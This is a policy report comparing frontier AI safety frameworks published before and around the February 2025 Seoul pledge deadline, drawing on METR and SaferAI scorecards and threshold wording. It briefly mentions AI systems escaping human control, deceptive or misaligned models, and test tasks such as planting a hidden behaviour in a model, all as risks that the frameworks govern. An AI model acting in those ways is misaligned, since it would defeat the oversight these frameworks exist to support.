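# Whether AI safety frameworks written for the February 2025 Seoul deadline were thinner than earlier ones

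## The Seoul pledge and the frameworks published before and after it

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September of that year and called it a "Responsible Scaling Policy". By March 2025 there were twelve frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

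At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France was to host in early 2025. Three leading developers already had one. Most of the others published theirs around the deadline, and critics have since asked whether the frameworks written to meet it committed companies to less than the earlier ones did.

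### If this capability, then this safeguard

The core of a framework is a developer's promise to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that would require stronger protection. The developer describes the threshold and tests its models for that ability. Some safeguards protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Others limit what users can do, for instance by training the model to refuse certain requests or by monitoring for misuse.

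OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), for example, scores each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model is "high" in that category if, among other things, it would give meaningfully better help in creating such a threat to someone with only basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course. At that level, OpenAI may not deploy the model until safeguards have brought the score back to "medium", and must also have hardened its security against theft. To measure the effect of the safeguards, OpenAI runs the same tests on versions of the model with and without them. If a model reaches "critical", OpenAI may continue developing it only if safeguards can bring the score down to "high".

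A framework works only if the developer notices a dangerous ability in time. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) and every three months. It planned to set the tests to trigger early, leaving a sixfold buffer before the point of concern. If a test triggered and the stronger safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training.

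Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, express the same logic in terms of risk management from aviation and nuclear power. When a measure of risk crosses a set threshold, a measure of control has to reach its own threshold, and a developer that cannot achieve that control should stop. They also say the developer should show why that amount of control is enough to keep the remaining risk below a level it has openly declared acceptable. Without that step, a framework may state clearly how the developer will respond to a risk, but the response may still be too weak.

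### What the companies promised

The Seoul pledge is short. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs, grouped under three outcomes:

- Companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models (paragraphs I to V).
- Companies are accountable for doing so, which includes assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources (paragraph VI).
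- Companies are appropriately transparent to outsiders, including governments (paragraphs VII and VIII).

Each company was to demonstrate all this by publishing "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the French summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. That gave the signatories a little under nine months. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), applied this requirement only where companies had "not done so already", so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had already published frameworks, did not have to write new ones.

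The most important commitments are in paragraphs II and IV. In paragraph II, the companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to explain how they chose them, and to give specific examples of intolerable situations. In paragraph IV, they promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could keep its risks below those thresholds. Together, these commitments follow the if-then logic of the early frameworks, now in a text that two governments had brokered.

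The pledge left most of the content to each company. It doesn't list dangerous capabilities or set a minimum security standard or a fixed interval between tests. A company could define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. Each company would assess for itself whether the remaining risk was low enough. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times, twice about testing and twice about involving governments. Companies could withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. On outside scrutiny, they only had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part.

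Governments had no thresholds of their own, so they could hardly have been more exact about them. As the Seoul summit closed, 27 nations agreed to start developing shared ones, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Companies were therefore setting their own limits before a common one existed.

Near the end of the pledge, however, the signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether someone has breached a threshold. Taken seriously, that rules out a threshold worded so loosely that no test result could count as crossing it. But the sentence does not specify who should be able to make the assessment, and a threshold that a company's own staff can apply may be useless to outsiders. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, was more optimistic, predicting in the press release that the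 pledge would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough for safety.

### Twelve frameworks in three groups

The twelve frameworks fall into three groups by date of first publication. The pre-pledge frameworks were published before 21 May 2024, the 2024 post-pledge frameworks between that day and the end of the year, and the deadline frameworks around February 2025.

| Group | Company and title | First published | First version and length | Joined the pledge |
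|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-pledge | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | 19 September 2023 | Version 1.0, 22 pages | 21 May 2024 |
| Pre-pledge | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | 18 December 2023 | Beta, 27 slide-like pages | 21 May 2024 |
| Pre-pledge | Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | 17 May 2024 | Version 1.0, 6 pages | 21 May 2024 (as Google) |
| 2024 post-pledge | Naver, *AI Safety Framework* | 17 June 2024 | About 8 pages | 21 May 2024 |
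| 2024 post-pledge | Magic, *AGI Readiness Policy* | 2024, after the pledge | Web page | 7 February 2025 |
| Deadline | Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* | Around February 2025 | At least 15 pages | 21 May 2024 |
| Deadline | G42, *Frontier AI Safety Framework* | Around February 2025 | – | 21 May 2024 |
| Deadline | Cohere, *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* | February 2025 | – | 21 May 2024 |
| Deadline | Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Around February 2025 | At least 11 pages | 21 May 2024 |
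| Deadline | Amazon, *Frontier Model Safety Framework* | February 2025 | – | 21 May 2024 |
| Deadline | xAI, *Risk Management Framework* | February 2025 | Draft | 21 May 2024 |
| Deadline | NVIDIA, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* | Around February 2025 | – | 7 February 2025 |

Some of these dates are more certain than others. The companies gave exact dates for the three pre-pledge documents. So did Naver, the South Korean internet company, whose framework has 17 June 2024 on its cover (NAVER, 2024). An English version on the company's blog is dated 7 August, which may explain why later dates circulate. File names suggest February 2025 for Cohere, Amazon and xAI. The frameworks from Meta, G42 (an AI company in Abu Dhabi), Microsoft and NVIDIA were out by March 2025, when METR listed all four. The page counts are less complete than the dates, and a dash marks a document whose page count has not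 been established. The minimum figures for Meta and Microsoft are the highest page numbers that METR cites in the December 2025 edition of its comparison.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official pledge page, records that more organisations joined on 7 February 2025, the Friday before the Paris summit. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as NVIDIA, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. The twelve companies that published frameworks are therefore ten of the original sixteen signatories and two of the four that joined later. Several other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, had published nothing when METR compiled its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

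The government-brokered pledge made the last group of frameworks less voluntary than the first, but only in degree. No law required any of the twelve documents when they first appeared, and the pledge describes its commitments as voluntary. All three companies that published frameworks before the pledge later signed it.

Those three did not write in isolation from governments either. Anthropic said in 2023 that its safety measures at the time overlapped substantially with promises it had made to the White House that July, and it named policy proposals in the UK, EU and US as one of its influences. OpenAI presented its framework as "one more way" of meeting its own July 2023 commitments. OpenAI (2023) had already described the framework, while it was still in development, in an update written for the UK's first AI safety summit. The UK government collected company safety policies around that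 summit.

Google DeepMind's framework is the most borderline case. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced it four days before the pledge, and Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company planned to discuss it in Seoul the following week. The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. The framework belongs in the first group because it appeared before the pledge, but it is weak evidence of what a company does without government scrutiny.

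The middle group contains only two frameworks, from Naver and Magic. Naver published its framework 27 days after signing the pledge, nearly eight months before the deadline. Magic published in 2024 before it had signed, and joined the pledge only days before the deadline. If the deadline frameworks are thinner, these two can help only a little in separating the effect of the deadline from the effect of being published later, because there are so few of them.

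### Form, substance and what "thinner" means

Two companies can publish frameworks with the same parts but differ greatly in how much they promise. A framework's form is the set of standard parts it contains. Its substance is how specific and binding those parts are, and therefore how well an outsider could tell whether the company kept its word. A framework is thin if it has little substance, whatever its length or form.

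METR checked each document for nine elements: capability thresholds, security for model weights, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, tests that draw out a model's full abilities, a timetable for testing, accountability, and a procedure for updates. In March 2025 it found all nine in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, G42 and Microsoft. Meta and Amazon had eight, Magic had seven, and Naver and xAI had five. Cohere and NVIDIA, whose frameworks were two of the seven written for the deadline, had three. The form had spread, but unevenly. The count also involves judgement. In the December edition METR credited NVIDIA with five elements and Cohere with four, although its index records no revision of either document.

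Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), published before the pledge, shows why a framework's substance takes closer reading than its form. It has seven capability thresholds, a five-step scale of security measures and a four-step scale of deployment safeguards, but Google DeepMind planned to decide later which steps each threshold would require. A reader could learn that a model able to help an amateur develop a known biological threat would call for more protection, but not whether that meant the second step of security or the fifth. The company called the framework exploratory and aimed to put it into practice by early 2025.

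Anthropic, by contrast, set a goal for its next level of dangerous capability of security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights. But it defined no firm thresholds beyond that level, promising to write them before it trained models that had reached it. OpenAI illustrated its scorecard with sample test results that had the letter X in place of percentages. The pre-pledge frameworks therefore don't provide a consistent standard for comparison, and a deadline framework could be thinner than Anthropic's and still more substantial than Google DeepMind's.

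Length is a poor guide to how thin these frameworks are. Google DeepMind's is six pages long, less than half the length of Meta's. The six-page figure comes from an Effective Altruism Forum post, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, whose title shows that criticism of thin frameworks began before the frameworks for the February 2025 deadline were written.

The date of comparison also matters, because some companies had revised their early frameworks by the time of the Paris summit. Anthropic was on version 2.0, dated 15 October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) on 4 February 2025, six days before the summit opened. OpenAI still had its Beta. METR's March count used the revised texts, so Google DeepMind's nine out of nine applies to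 its second version.

Comparing the companies' first versions is the better test of the deadline's effect because it puts each company at the same stage of its own experience. The later companies did have published examples to copy, which if anything made their task easier. Comparing the documents in force in February 2025 better shows how much protection they offered that month, but it favors Anthropic, which had seventeen months of practice that Cohere and xAI had not had.

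A company can also be exact about one thing and vague about another, so a single verdict on a whole document may hide these differences. The first question is whether the seven deadline frameworks, as first published, were less specific and less binding than the first versions of the three pre-pledge frameworks on thresholds, on safeguards and promises to stop, or on governance. The second is whether the answer changes when the seven are compared with the versions of those three frameworks in force in February 2025.

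## What the scorecards show

METR and SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, have each assessed all twelve frameworks. METR recorded which of nine standard elements each framework contains, which is mainly a measure of form. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks on 65 criteria that reward detail and firm wording, which comes closer to measuring substance. Neither team grouped the companies by when their frameworks were published, so the group averages below are new calculations from both teams' published figures, with every company counting equally.

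### Which parts each framework contains

METR's December 2025 table marks each of nine elements as present or absent, and a company can get credit without promising much. The accountability element, for instance, consists of intentions to set up internal and external oversight. All twelve frameworks include it, along with safeguards for deployed models and some mention of updating the policy. All but Naver's include security measures for model weights. These four elements therefore do little to distinguish the companies.

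The other five vary more between frameworks. Nine frameworks have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment and nine have a timetable for testing, though not the same nine each time. Eight have conditions for halting development. Only seven include a commitment to tests that draw out a model's full abilities.

Most of the gaps are in a few documents. The deadline frameworks average 7.1 elements, but hardly any are close to that figure. The frameworks from Meta, G42 and Microsoft include every element, and Amazon's lacks only the conditions for halting development. The frameworks from xAI, NVIDIA and Cohere lack between a third and just over half of the elements.

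The pre-pledge frameworks average 9.0, partly because the list comes from METR's original report of August 2024, which described what the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common|METR.

Those three were therefore almost certain to get full marks, and the list could omit a useful part that only a later company had thought of. The count measures how completely later companies reproduced the early form, so it can't establish that the early frameworks were better.

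There is no steady decline with time, either. The two 2024 post-pledge frameworks average 6.0, less than the deadline group.

The result also depends a little on the edition. The deadline frameworks average 6.4 in METR's March 2025 counts, which are closer to the first versions.

### How SaferAI turned wording into scores

With 65 criteria and twelve companies, Stelling and colleagues had 780 scores to give. For each one they published the supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement. The criteria belong to four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

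- Risk identification: how a company finds known and unknown risks, and how it works out the steps by which they could cause harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and which thresholds follow from that.
- Risk treatment: its safeguards, and how it checks that they still work.
- Risk governance: who decides, who advises and challenges them, and who audits the result.

A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the matter and 10% if the framework only acknowledges it. Limited detail earns 25%, adequate information with important gaps 50%, and substantial detail with minor gaps 75%. Excellent treatment earns 90% and exemplary treatment 100%. On a few criteria, a company can earn its score in either of two ways, so strong outside verification can make up for weak evidence from the company itself.

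Frameworks score lower when their wording leaves the company discretion. In several places where xAI's February 2025 framework said the company "would" act, the August version said it "may". Stelling and colleagues marked the August version down for this on outside verification, incident procedures and information sharing. This matters here because a promise that a company can drop at will is thin, however detailed it is.

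The weights within each dimension also affect the result. Risk analysis, for example, is worth 25% of the total score. Turning a company's risk tolerance into working thresholds makes up 65% of that dimension, and a policy of pausing development when controls fall short makes up a fifth of that portion, or 3.25% of the total. In the METR count, halting conditions make up two of the nine elements. A reader who thinks a promise to stop is the most important part of a framework may find the SaferAI weight too low, and a company that strengthened only that promise would hardly move up the ranking.

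All the scores are low. The median is 18%, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score only a little over 50%. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria largely from industries that have had decades to develop their methods, so the scores are more useful for comparing the companies than for judging whether any of them is safe enough.

The two instruments differ most clearly on oversight. METR gives all twelve companies credit for accountability, while SaferAI's governance scores for them range from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic.

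### The scores grouped by date

The table combines element counts from METR with scores from Stelling and colleagues' December 2025 study, as revised in 2026. The revision changed no company's overall score by more than one percentage point.

| Framework | Elements (of 9) | Overall score | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
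| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| **Pre-pledge average** | **9.0** | **29.0%** | **26.7%** | **23.3%** | **35.3%** | **32.0%** |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| **2024 post-pledge average** | **6.0** | **10.5%** | **9.5%** | **10.5%** | **8.0%** | **14.0%** |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
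| Meta | 9 | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| **Deadline average** | **7.1** | **17.3%** | **14.4%** | **15.9%** | **18.0%** | **20.7%** |

The pre-pledge companies average 29%, against 17.3% for the deadline companies and 10.5% for Magic and Naver. They score higher than the deadline companies in every dimension, with the widest gap in risk treatment (about 17 points) and the narrowest in risk analysis (about 7). No company did well in risk analysis, where the best score is OpenAI's 28%, so the narrow gap is little evidence that the later companies did well there.

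The more complete frameworks generally scored higher. Every framework with at least eight elements scored 18% or more, and every framework with fewer scored 16% or less. A company can't get a good score for a part it left out, so some of the low deadline average comes from missing parts, especially in the frameworks of Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI.

Six frameworks contain all nine elements that METR counts, so comparing them helps show whether the later frameworks are also thinner where the parts are present. The three pre-pledge frameworks average 29%, while the other three, from Meta, G42 and Microsoft, average 21%. The difference is about 11 points in both risk identification and risk treatment, 6 in governance and 4 in risk analysis. This is the best evidence in the two scorecards that later companies adopted the form of the earlier frameworks more than their substance.

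Leaving out the incomplete frameworks reduces the gap from almost 12 points to 8, which suggests that missing parts account for some of it.

### Two companies account for the gap

The pre-pledge average is high because of Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind scored 20%, below G42's 24% and Meta's 21%. Its score was less than 3 points above the deadline group's average, so anyone who compared that group with Google DeepMind alone would conclude that the deadline had made very little difference.

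Google DeepMind's place in the order is not very secure. Meta's average across the four dimensions is less than one point higher, and Meta scored much better on modelling how risks could lead to harm but lower on safeguards. G42 leads Google DeepMind only because of governance, where it scored 38% and Google DeepMind 12%. On the other three dimensions together, Google DeepMind is ahead of G42 and level with Meta. But being level with Meta still does not support the idea that the early frameworks were far better than the later ones.

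Of the 120 possible groups of three from the ten pre-pledge and deadline frameworks, only two have a higher average score than the actual pre-pledge group. Both keep Anthropic and OpenAI but replace Google DeepMind, one with G42 and the other with Meta. The gap between pre-pledge and deadline frameworks is therefore large for groups of this size, but it comes from Anthropic and OpenAI scoring higher than the rest.

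The result also depends on where one draws the line between early and late. Naver and Magic published well before the deadline and could reasonably be counted as early. The five early frameworks would then average 21.6%, against 17.3% for the deadline group, and the gap would shrink from almost 12 points to about 4. About one in five of the 792 possible groups of five among the twelve companies would average at least 21.6%, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

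Google DeepMind's framework, which came out only days before the pledge, is the other borderline case. Moving it to the deadline group widens the gap instead, raising the early average to 33.5% and leaving the later one almost unchanged at 17.6%. Neither regrouping is obviously wrong, and with so few companies, each can change the gap by several points.

The result depends much more on which companies belong in each group than on how the four dimensions, such as governance, are weighted. With any one dimension left out, the three pre-pledge companies still score between 10 and 14 points higher than the seven deadline companies.

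### Scores for later versions, and grades from the deadline itself

A more basic problem with using these figures to compare early and late documents is that Stelling and colleagues scored the versions current in 2025, not first editions. They scored Google DeepMind's version 3.0 and the framework that had replaced OpenAI's Beta. METR likewise used Google DeepMind's version 3.0, OpenAI's Version 2 and Anthropic's version 2.2 in its December table. The averages therefore compare companies that started early with companies that started late, using texts that the early starters had revised after the pledge.

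The early companies had more time to improve their frameworks, but companies also removed things when they revised them. OpenAI dropped the Beta version's process for finding unknown categories of catastrophic risk, and the later version scored 0% for finding unknown risks, a group of criteria worth 5% of the total. Stelling and colleagues also lowered several of Google DeepMind's scores when version 3.0 replaced version 2.0, and several of xAI's after its August revision. Comparing first editions might show a larger or smaller gap, but nobody has scored all twelve in the same way.

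One set of grades dates from the deadline. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker and announced the results on 19 February 2025, nine days after the Paris summit opened. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had failed to publicly fulfil at least one part of the pledge. A summary in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, divides those ten into four that partly complied and six that fell short.

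The six Fs may reflect missing frameworks more than thin ones. Six of the original signatories are not on METR's list of twelve. According to METR, IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its own devices. Stelling and colleagues found no published framework from the other four: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. If these six received the Fs, Meta and xAI, which both wrote their frameworks for the deadline, were among the four that partly complied.

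That would fit the pattern in the SaferAI scores, but the early companies did not score well in the tracker, where the best framework got a B-. The Midas Project credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks that experts had warned about, such as biological weapons and deceptive AI. It also found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete across all the companies, and named OpenAI alongside Microsoft.

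The grades are also less systematic than the SaferAI scores. The tracker's author, who posts on the forum LessWrong as tylerjohnston, called them "one opinionated take" and advised readers not to take them too seriously. The grades covered the quality of the written commitments and, where there was evidence, whether companies had carried them out, so a low grade could reflect weak commitments or a failure to carry them out.

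The same companies lead a much later ranking, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the first three places. Anthropic got a C+ and the other two a C, with Meta fourth and xAI seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index puts Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, whereas SaferAI ranked Meta higher. It is weak evidence about the February 2025 documents, because safety frameworks are only one of its six domains and the institute has used SaferAI's ratings as an input to that domain in the past.

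### What a score for a document can't measure

G42's score calls for some caution. Stelling and colleagues' own organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which scored highest of the seven deadline frameworks. This needn't mean they were lenient, since an organisation with firm views on what a framework should contain will naturally help write one that fits those views. Leaving G42 out lowers the deadline average from 17.3% to 16.2%, so any favouritism would have made the gap between earlier and later frameworks look smaller than it is.

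The scores also involve judgement. In the first version of the study, one researcher scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed the scores, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. That makes the scoring more consistent across companies, but a separate team might still have reached different numbers. It might well have ranked G42, Meta and Google DeepMind differently, because their scores are only a few points apart.

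Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge a limitation: they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were. Their scale measures how much a company specified and how firmly it promised, which is most of what "substance" means in this report. It doesn't measure whether a well-specified safeguard would work.

The scores also don't measure what companies do. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. SaferAI's earlier ratings also counted model cards and research papers. The team dropped these because large companies publish more of them, and because a framework is a continuing commitment while a paper describes what a company did once. This makes the comparison fairer to smaller companies, but it also means a developer with careful internal practices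 and a vague framework will score badly.

For 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in model capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The leaders might have something to learn from these companies. But a company whose models are further from the thresholds for dangerous capabilities may also find it easier to promise strict measures, because it faces less pressure to carry them out. This is a reason to be careful with G42's lead over Google DeepMind, since a promise to pause or to pay for an audit requires little of a company until it has a model to which the promise applies.

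## How precisely the frameworks define dangerous capabilities

The Seoul pledge called for thresholds whose breach someone could assess. Five details make a capability threshold specific enough for that:

- a named threat, such as building a biological weapon, because "severe harm" could mean almost anything
- an actor of stated skill, because a model that helps a trained virologist may be no use to a beginner
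- a baseline, such as what the same person could do with a search engine, because any textbook gives some help
- a measurable test, including the result that counts as crossing
- a stated consequence, so that the company has to do something in particular once a model crosses

### Eight thresholds for biological weapons

METR found capability thresholds in nine frameworks. xAI's relied on benchmark scores, while the other eight described in words what a dangerous model could do. The table compares what those eight companies first published about biological weapons, which many of them treat together with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN). Google DeepMind's baseline and test come instead from version 2.0 of its framework.

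| Company | Threat | Actor | Baseline | Test result that counts | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Catastrophic misuse in general | Non-state attackers, skill not stated | Search engines and textbooks | Tests still in development | Listed security and deployment measures, or a pause |
| OpenAI ("high" level) | Creating a CBRN threat | Someone with basic training, or an expert for novel threats | Textbooks and search engines | None | No deployment until safeguards lower the risk; tighter security |
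| Google DeepMind | Known biological threats | Amateur | None named (version 2.0) | None (version 2.0) | Undecided |
| Magic | A viable pandemic agent or a novel threat | Non-expert, or an expert for novel threats | None named | Tests promised later | Stronger security |
| Meta | Three outcomes, divided into five scenarios | Low, moderate or high skill, by scenario | Whatever else would make the scenario possible | None | Restricted access, or an end to development |
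| G42 | Developing a biological weapon | Someone with introductory biology | None named | None | One of four security levels |
| Microsoft ("high" level) | Known or novel CBRN threats | STEM education, or a PhD for novel threats | Public information | None | Risk level informs safeguards and deployment |
| Amazon | Producing and deploying a CBRN weapon | Non-expert | Public research and tools such as internet search | None | "Appropriate safeguards" |

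None of the eight frameworks gave a test result for biology that would count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic was still developing its tests with outside experts, and acknowledged disagreements about which threats to test for. OpenAI called its risk levels speculative and left the details of testing to a scorecard that it planned to update often. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" while risk assessment is still developing. Even an outsider who saw all of a company's test results would therefore have to rely on the company's judgement of whether the model's help was "meaningful".

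The oldest threshold, Anthropic's, was the least exact about the actor's skill. It applied to any model that substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe, whether by spreading abilities, lowering costs or enabling new methods of attack. Anthropic expected non-state attackers to benefit first, but didn't say how much training they would have. G42, which wrote its framework for the deadline, specified a person with only introductory biology experience.

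Anthropic later revised its threshold to be more exact than any in the table. The revised wording, which METR quoted in March 2025, compares what people with a basic STEM background could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. This wording may not have been in force at the Paris summit. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 31 March.

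Microsoft's thresholds closely resemble OpenAI's, with the same four levels. Both companies reserve "critical" for highly dangerous novel threats or for known threats that people with little or no skill could create. Microsoft added some detail, such as defining an expert as someone with PhD-level education. Its "high" level for known threats concerns people with a STEM education, while OpenAI's concerns a student on an introductory course, whom a model would probably be able to help only later. But Microsoft's attacker also has to deliver the weapon, which makes the threshold harder to reach. In this case, a company writing for the deadline adopted much of the substance of an earlier threshold as well as its form. OpenAI ruled out deployment above "medium", while Microsoft was less definite and used the risk level to inform its decisions.

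Exact wording can also set a threshold too high. Amazon's threshold requires a model to enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, so a model that helped someone make one but not use it might not count. Magic's requires the non-expert to be able to synthesise an agent capable of causing a pandemic, which leaves out many lesser weapons. More than a year before the deadline, the blogger thezvi wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI's critical thresholds seemed too high and that the framework was very vague in several places.

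G42 and Magic don't specify a baseline against which to compare a model's help. G42 counts "detailed advice" as one way of enabling a beginner, but a good textbook also provides that. Amazon avoided this problem by counting only help beyond what public research and existing tools provide.

Anthropic and OpenAI are most clearly ahead in the last column of the table, because they tied their thresholds to particular measures or to a ban on deployment. Google DeepMind did this only in version 2.0, which recommended security at roughly the second of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. That level should stop most opportunistic attempts by professionals. The deadline frameworks in the table describe the threat, actor and baseline about as specifically as the pre-pledge ones.

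### Thresholds with numbers

Vague thresholds are common in all three groups. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the twelve companies 10% or less for defining thresholds quantitatively. The other four (Anthropic, OpenAI, Magic and Amazon) include at least one company from each group, and none scored above 25%. The pre-pledge companies average 20% on this criterion and the deadline companies about 8%, but the pre-pledge companies' scores are for revised versions of their frameworks.

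Anthropic's first framework did contain one threshold that an outsider could have scored, for a model's ability to act and copy itself without human help. The company listed five sample tasks, which it described as placeholders and expected to change substantially. The tasks, each of which would take a human expert between two and eight hours, included adding a hidden behaviour to an open model and exploiting a flaw in a web service. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic thought that developers could easily improve a model with a 10% success rate. A model would cross the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks, meaning three of the five.

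Magic's threshold for cyberattacks included numbers. One part covered models that made it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure. Another covered models that gave a talented computer science undergraduate a substantial chance of breaking such infrastructure with three months and $1 million of computing. These figures are more exact than most companies' wording, though they would be hard to measure. Magic's framework has one of the lowest overall scores, so a thin framework can still contain a fairly specific threshold.

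xAI's draft went furthest in naming tests. METR reproduced its four example thresholds for biology:

| Test | Example threshold | Reference score given by xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 22.1% (average expert virologist) |
| WMDP-Bio | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) |
| LAB-Bench ProtocolQA | 50% | 79% (human experts) |
| BioLP-bench | 20% | 38.4% (average expert) |

An outsider could have compared Grok's published scores with such figures, and could have run at least the open-source LAB-Bench. But xAI wrote every threshold as "X%", gave a number only as an example, and said the thresholds "could be used". OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, had already exceeded one of these example numbers by 17 percentage points. xAI said such benchmarks could measure both Grok's dangerous abilities and its resistance to misuse, and a threshold that low makes more sense for measuring resistance.

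xAI's draft was also unclear about what would happen if a model reached a threshold. It said Grok would apply stronger safeguards when it received a request that posed a foreseeable risk of large-scale violence, so the trigger in that passage was a user's request rather than a test score. Still, the draft shows that not all the thresholds written for the deadline were vague, although xAI removed the figures in August 2025.

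### Defining the harm

Meta started with the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, described scenarios in which an attacker could cause each one, and identified the abilities a model would need to contribute. One cyber outcome, for example, is a fully automated attack on a well-protected company network. In the scenario, the attacker gets into the network, finds sensitive data and steals it, for much less than such services cost on the black market. One ability involved is solving complex hacking exercises as reliably as a professional.

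For chemical and biological weapons, Meta described three outcomes:

- Attackers with low or moderate skill obtain known weapons of medium impact.
- Highly skilled attackers obtain biological weapons as harmful as known high-impact agents.
- Highly skilled attackers develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities.

In one scenario for the first outcome, a small group of people with low or moderate skill can consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) calls this kind of threshold "outcome-based" and says it links a model to the harm someone could ultimately cause. The Forum, an industry body, considers capability thresholds a good compromise because they are a better guide to risk than the computing power used in training and easier to measure than the risk itself.

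Meta scored highest, at 75%, for describing in words how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues allowed companies to do this with a scenario. OpenAI and xAI scored 50% and Anthropic 25%. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it linked its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms. It also declined to set a tolerance for the risk of misaligned models (those with aims their developers did not intend), saying its thresholds for that risk were exploratory.

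Google DeepMind's score is for version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, but the first version also set its thresholds at levels where models "may pose severe risks". Anthropic's first framework was more specific about the size of the harm, giving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe.

The deadline companies do slightly better on this criterion, averaging 31% against 28% for the pre-pledge companies. Without xAI, the two groups are level. xAI's score is for its August version, which set a limit of a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. No company paired its description of the harm with a probability it would accept, so even readers of Meta's framework can't tell how likely an outcome must be for Meta to consider it too risky.

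Meta's scenarios have other weaknesses. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, said the thresholds for the cyber outcomes seemed very high. One requires a model to find and exploit flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more to find. Meta also scored 0% for quantitative thresholds, since it named no test result at which a model would make a scenario possible.

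### The "uniquely enable" test

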